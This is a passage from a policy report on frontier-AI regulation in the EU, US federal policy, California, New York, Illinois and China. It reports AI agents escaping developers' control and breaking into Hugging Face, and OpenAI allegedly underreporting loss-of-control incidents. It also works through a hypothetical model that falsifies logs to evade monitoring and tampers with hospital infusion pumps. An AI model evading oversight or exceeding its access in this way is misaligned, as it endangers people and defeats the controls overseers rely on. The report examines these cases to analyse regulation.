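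The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and these agents were being tested. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

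The text of the AI Act does not clearly cover a model's escape. An escape has effects in Europe, but it does not obviously count as placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, because the risks a provider must assess include those from development. This argument would work best against a company whose model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened. If the model was still unreleased, the company could reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that the definition excludes its model until release. Timing may also matter, since the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission had any power to fine.

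The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. One possible ground was a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, although some headlines had already called the October requests an investigation. As of those reports, the Commission had not announced a fine against any developer under the general-purpose rules or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

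## The US federal reporting order, its repeal and the dispute over state laws

Starting in January 2024, American developers had to answer federal questions about their frontier models, eighteen months before the EU's duties for such models began. The American requirement came from a presidential order rather than legislation and lasted less than a year.

### The reporting duty

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, but section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) also affected private companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a dual-use foundation model. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies likely to be covered.

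A developer had to report on three subjects:

- Training: what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the process from interference.
- Weights: who owned and held them, and how the company guarded them.
- Safety tests: the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws by attacking it, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require those tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had nothing to report about it.

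These duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total power. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, though no real cluster sustains that. The government would therefore know who could train a reportable model, even if they had announced no plans to.

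On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan at Stanford the same day, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The law keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned from them.

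In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had reported, that would have been about 333 hours each, a small burden for companies of this size.

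The department never finished the rule, and the timetable is probably enough to explain why. Public comments closed on 11 October, just over three months before Donald Trump took office, and he had promised to repeal the order the rule was meant to carry out. His officials could have tried to complete the rule under the underlying statute but did not.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

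That statute was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. Its best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other contracts or subsidise production. Trump and Biden both used the act to get medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. For AI, Biden relied on section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used that section to survey industries that supply the armed forces.

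In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion, but only to carry out the Act, whose purpose is to keep vital goods available, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to producing anything for defence. She also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress handed over a power of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so.

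The Commerce Department justified the reporting requirement in its proposed rule. It said that manufacturers already used AI in military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, and that more capable models would improve these products. The government therefore needed to know which American companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act expressly allows studies of whether industry can support national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes some of the Act's powers as potentially broad.

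The government had the better argument on the wording of the statute. Mehra's examples of vague aims, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing the displacement of workers, come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. She also accepted that Trump could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if the purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries, so she objected more to Biden's reasons than to compulsory reporting.

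The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls the public objections "legally dubious" but raises the concern that earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely and in peacetime. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had complained that even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent quarterly system would have been. Nobody had sued by mid-2024, and the repeal left the legal question undecided.

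### Repeal and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that the Congressional Research Service identifies as Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, undo any that hindered American dominance in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days.

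The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It recommended more than 90 actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the country's position abroad, including faster permits for data centres, support for open models and exports of American AI. The plan did not restore the duty to report training runs, but it gave CAISI, the renamed federal testing institute, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and of examining Chinese models.

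Frontier-model testing survived because it depended on the institute's agreements with developers, not on the reporting duty. The government could still test a model that a developer offered, but it no longer had a standing requirement for developers to disclose that they were training one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, also outlasted the order, although the Action Plan recommended removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

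The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. By then, states were writing most of the country's new AI laws.

### The argument over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can write it into a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A federal agency can also preempt state law through a regulation if Congress has given it the power to do so. A president cannot preempt state law merely by signing an order.

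Trump argued for a single national set of rules in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders. He also said that American companies were in a race with foreign adversaries, by which US officials usually mean China, and that excessive regulation could make them lose their lead.

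The point about borders is somewhat persuasive for frontier models. A developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a large state with strict rules can influence a product used across the country. People in Texas may then be affected by the choices of legislators they did not elect.

The main argument against preemption was that Congress had no federal rule to replace the state laws. If it removed them without passing its own standard, developers would face no AI-specific rules anywhere in the country. Existing laws on fraud or negligence might still apply, but they mostly take effect after someone has been harmed.

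The number of state proposals also made the patchwork of state laws look worse than it was. Mehra counted 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, of which 80 became law. The frontier laws that followed were few and similar, and they exempted smaller companies from the heaviest duties, so the complaint about start-ups applied more to broader laws on hiring or lending. As for competition with China, a safety report costs very little compared with training a frontier model, though a law that delayed releases or exposed developers to large lawsuits could matter more.

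Many people on both sides would have accepted a federal standard that replaced state laws. They disagreed about how strict that standard should be and whether Congress should block state laws before agreeing on one.

### The ten-year moratorium

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal preemption of state AI laws, and Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also pressed for national rules. That May, House Republicans added to Trump's tax and spending bill a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill contained no federal safety standard to replace those laws. The House passed the bill by one vote.

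The Senate was considering the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal finances. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, therefore tied it to federal broadband money. States would get a share of the funds in return for giving up regulation. Opponents included Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

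Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for protecting performers from AI imitations, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, as part of the annual defence bill, but failed.

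### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He could not cancel state AI laws, so he ordered federal agencies to challenge them in court, withhold money from states and look for existing federal powers that might override the laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that three steps due on 11 March were incomplete or unannounced six weeks later.

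| Measure | Responsible | Deadline | Position in late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | Justice Department | 10 January | Department had joined a suit against Colorado |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | 11 March | Not published |
| Loss of some broadband money for states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March | Not published |
| Statement on when consumer-protection law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March | Promised "very soon" |
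| Inquiry into a national reporting standard | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| Proposal for legislation | White House advisers | None | Published in March |

The funding threat applied to money left over in a $42 billion programme to extend internet access, specifically funds for purposes other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Courts expect conditions on grants to states to be clear in the statute, and Congress had not mentioned AI regulation when it created the broadband programme. The order limited the penalty to what federal law allowed.

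The Federal Trade Commission's task rested on the unusual theory that a state law forcing a company to change a model's truthful answers might require deception, which federal law bans in business. That theory would not obviously affect a law that only required a developer to publish its safety policy. The Federal Communications Commission's inquiry was more relevant to frontier laws, because a federal disclosure standard could displace state reporting rules. But Congress has not clearly given that commission authority over AI models, and the inquiry was scheduled to begin only after the Commerce Department produced its list.

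The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Trump's order had required the proposal to spare lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burdened AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. The proposal therefore did little to address the complaint that nothing would replace those laws. Axios described the four-page text as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

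### The case against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in 2024, was the only state law Trump's order singled out. It covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and businesses using the systems had to complete yearly impact assessments.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's law was due to take effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to redesign or retrain its Grok model to express Colorado's view of fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law would cover a system developed and used elsewhere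 if it affected a single Colorado resident. This second claim was difficult to make because in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states, and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has effects elsewhere.

On 24 April the Justice Department announced that it had intervened in xAI's challenge to the Colorado law, and the court allowed it to join. The department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, it objected that the law required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects but permitted some discrimination to promote diversity. The complaint, quoted in Prentzel's (2026) *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado*, went further and claimed that the law "obligates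 AI developers and deployers to discriminate".

That overstates what the text required. The exemption allowed companies to use AI to widen a pool of applicants or redress past discrimination, but did not require them to. The definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, though Trump's order omitted "unlawful" when quoting it. The department could still argue that a company would adjust its results by race or sex to avoid being sued.

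Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new federal proposal still named it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The administration had wanted the law gone, but its role in the repeal is uncertain. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 after businesses complained, before Trump signed his order.

Informal pressure may have mattered more than the order's slower measures. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which it could do without a legal argument about broadband grants or deceptive practices.

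In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. The order's exception for child safety covered only the proposed legislation, so it did not restrict the department's choice of lawsuits. Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota ban was aimed specifically at frontier models.

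## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The first major state bill aimed at frontier models was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have made developers liable if they failed to take proper care to prevent a catastrophe, but it never became law. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted over the next two years mostly require developers to publish their precautions and report accidents.

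### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to versions that someone had fine-tuned at a cost above $10 million. The version that the legislature passed had these main clauses:

- Before training: the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy.
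- Before release: the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.
- Audits: from 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.
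- Incidents: the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.
- Computing companies: a firm that rented out a large computing cluster had to identify any customer able to train a covered model on it, and be able to cut that customer off.
- Penalties: up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

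"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court considers what a careful company would have done in the same position. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer released it without any filter although its competitors all blocked such questions. The developer would have had trouble convincing a court that it had taken reasonable care, even if its own safety plan allowed the release.

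These requirements went further than Europe's. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. EU legislators had never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing companies.

### Supporters, opponents and the August amendments

The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies and, late in the process, Elon Musk.

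OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government. Meta and other supporters of open models worried that developers could be held liable for what other people did with their published weights. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the bill would harm universities and small developers, which depend on such weights. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

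Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and he accepted many of its suggestions in August. The amendments dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

The most important change limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The earlier text allowed penalties for poor safety practices alone, but the amended bill allowed them only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court to order a company to stop. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

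### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that a large model would face strict rules even for the most basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

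Newsom was right that a model's size is an unreliable guide to its danger. Four months after his veto, DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models with training compute far below the bill's threshold. But the most serious dangers of 2026 appeared first in the largest developers' most advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have missed some dangerous models, but that was a better reason to add smaller models to the bill than to leave the largest ones without rules.

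SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also fits poorly with his argument. It uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An early draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, but the final text omitted this. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may instead advise legislators on whom the law should cover. Newsom's veto message makes more sense as an objection to the earlier bill's strictness than to its threshold.

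### From liability to "trust but verify"

Newsom asked three academics to propose an alternative: Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report based its principles on "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan used about arms control with the Soviet Union.

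The report proposed trusting developers to choose their own safety methods, because they knew the technology best, and giving outsiders the means to verify what developers said about those methods. It recommended public disclosure, evaluation by independent experts, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on the dangers of smoking. A transparency rule would make such concealment harder without requiring legislators to agree first on how dangerous the product was.

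Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 he rewrote it around the report and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version required outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Verification is the weakest part of the final law, which requires developers only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

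*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom's veto was probably another reason, since Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that these developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

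The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state does not decide whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer could warn of a serious danger in its framework, release the model anyway, and still comply fully.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 does not cover a contractor who tests models, or a data-centre engineer who sees that someone has switched off a safety system. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer.

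The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

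### Who must hear about an incident, and when

Suppose an imaginary company, Tamarack, has $2 billion in revenue and a model above the compute threshold. At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying activity logs while doing routine programming inside the company. It has used the resulting gap in monitoring to gain access to systems that control hospital equipment, but has not changed anything.

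This looks like the fourth kind of incident. Under SB 53, Tamarack has 15 days, until 16 March, to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the report must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which will also be in force by then, allows Tamarack only 72 hours, so its report there is due by nine o'clock on Thursday 4 March.

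At noon on Wednesday the engineers find that the model did alter the settings on one hospital's infusion pumps, and patients could die. Tamarack now has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. Neither deadline requires Tamarack to warn the hospital, though it would be reckless not to.

California officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), they may remove sensitive details first, and the public cannot get the report through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized summaries.

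If the model had only broken into another company's network and copied some files, Tamarack might have had nothing to report in California, because nobody was hurt and the catastrophic risk may not have increased. Tamarack would have had to report the break-in under the EU's code of practice, as Larkspur did.

### New York and Illinois

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version kept a central idea from SB 1047, a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators replace much of the text with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones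 to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as California |
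| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on safety incidents | None | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Same as California | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| What it added | The first framework and reporting duties in the United States | A shorter deadline and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Independent checks on developers |

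Illinois made the largest addition by restoring the outside checks that California and New York had removed. CSIS notes that Michigan is considering a similar requirement. New York's loss of whistleblower protection is harder to defend, because such protection costs companies little and whistleblowers often give the earliest warning of a problem.

The federal campaign for preemption did not stop these laws, but the threat of preemption gave governors a reason to keep them similar. The similarity also helps developers, since most of what they write to comply with California's law will also meet New York's requirements.

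### Campaign money

The industry also turned to elections. In November 2025, before Hochul had signed Bores's bill, Leading the Future, the fund that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed, named him as its first target in his run for Congress. Meta had set up a separate committee that August to spend tens of millions of dollars on state races in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

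This money is hard to tie to any particular amendment. The new funds appeared in August 2025, too late to explain the defeat of SB 1047, and companies were already lobbying legislators directly. Announcing Bores as a target may still have warned other state politicians that they could be targeted for writing such a law, but it didn't stop Illinois from passing a stricter one eight months later. In November 2026 California voters elected Wiener, who had written both of the state's frontier bills, to succeed Pelosi in Congress.

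### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a dispute about compliance followed within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting outside human control, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

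The dispute depended on how OpenAI had worded its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues had pointed out wording as a weakness in such documents. SB 53 also allows developers to change their commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

The break-ins by AI agents that summer were a bigger test. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. It was the first state lawsuit over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta relied on California's older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

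SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may help explain that choice. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, but it injured nobody and happened during a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a critical safety incident. The state could answer that the agents had evaded the company's controls in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe, but it would have to prove deception as well as a break-in.

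The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory had found, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims.

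The state is asking for court orders, the return of any profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

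The Carnegie Endowment reviewed the law that month in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by a team led by Scott Singer. The paper describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. It argues that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about enough serious incidents.

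It is also unclear to the researchers which companies SB 53 covers. Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers now rarely publish these figures. Anthropic had no model on that list but still published a compliance framework for the law. California therefore relies partly on companies to recognise that the law applies to them.

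Few people understand such laws well enough to advise on them, and companies hire those who do. By the time the report appeared, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, had moved to OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves do not discredit the report, which disclosed them, but they show how hard it will be for the state to find experts with no ties to the companies.

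### Whether transparency is enough

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the approach of all three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that prescribed one testing method in 2024 might have been useless for the agents of 2026. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case, and prefers rules based on demonstrated risks to government approval of each model.

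Critics reply that the company still decides whether its model is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom saying the law "does a little, not enough".

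The events of 2026 mostly support the critics on verification. Bonta's investigators had subpoenas and, if the complaint is accurate, learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had chosen to make public. The events are weaker evidence for state approval of releases, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models still in testing, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late. SB 1047's duties began before training and might have applied in time, but nobody can know whether they would have led OpenAI to monitor its agents better.

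### Auditors and a power to shut models down

California began to fill the gap in verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and honesty. Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws establish who may audit a model and how, but they do not require frontier developers to have an audit, as Illinois does.

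Newsom also appointed four experts to advise on stronger rules, and released the state's recommendations on 18 November, two days after Bonta's lawsuit. The experts were Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, Rob Reich of Stanford, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main proposals. The state, not the developer, would write the minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and use.

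CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. The state might also assign auditors to developers, because auditors have a reason to please a company that hires them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

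Developers would also have to show that they could shut a model down, as SB 1047 had required. The new proposal goes further by letting officials order the shutdown themselves. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would lift it when the immediate danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

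Such an order would do little about a model whose weights were already public. It would also depend on officials learning of the danger in time, so the shorter reporting deadline and the auditors' access matter as much as the power to issue the order.

Another proposal is for California to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, and to make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A cap would be the most intrusive rule in any of these laws, because it would limit research inside a company before there was a model to test. It would also be hard to define. By 2026 Anthropic's models already wrote most of the company's code, so the state would have to decide when helping human researchers became self-improvement.

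The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and they cover only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said in a statement that the company welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Wiener plans to introduce an AI safety bill in Congress once he takes his seat.

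## China's rules and the choices of the UK, South Korea, Japan and Canada

China has regulated AI services for longer than any American state. Since August 2023, companies there have also had to satisfy officials before opening a chatbot to the public, a step that neither the EU nor California requires. The officials mainly check whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable.

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but three years later China had still not enacted one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In the meantime, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that also oversees internet censorship, has issued binding rules for one kind of service after another.

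| Kind of service | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File the algorithm with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Verify users' identities; label content that could mislead people |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before public launch; use lawful training data; block prohibited content |
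| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Warn users who become dependent; protect children |

China's new rules reuse parts of its old ones. The 2022 filing system, built for news and video feeds, now also covers chatbots. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that they could spread opinions or bring people together. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that China classifies risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, whereas Europe looks at harm to individual rights. That description fits the filing rules but not all the others, since the 2022 provisions also require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their work.

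The labelling rules also apply to platforms where people share content. When someone uploads an AI-generated picture to a social network, the network must check the metadata and add a notice. If the hidden label is missing but the network detects signs of AI, it must tell viewers that the picture is suspected to be AI-generated.

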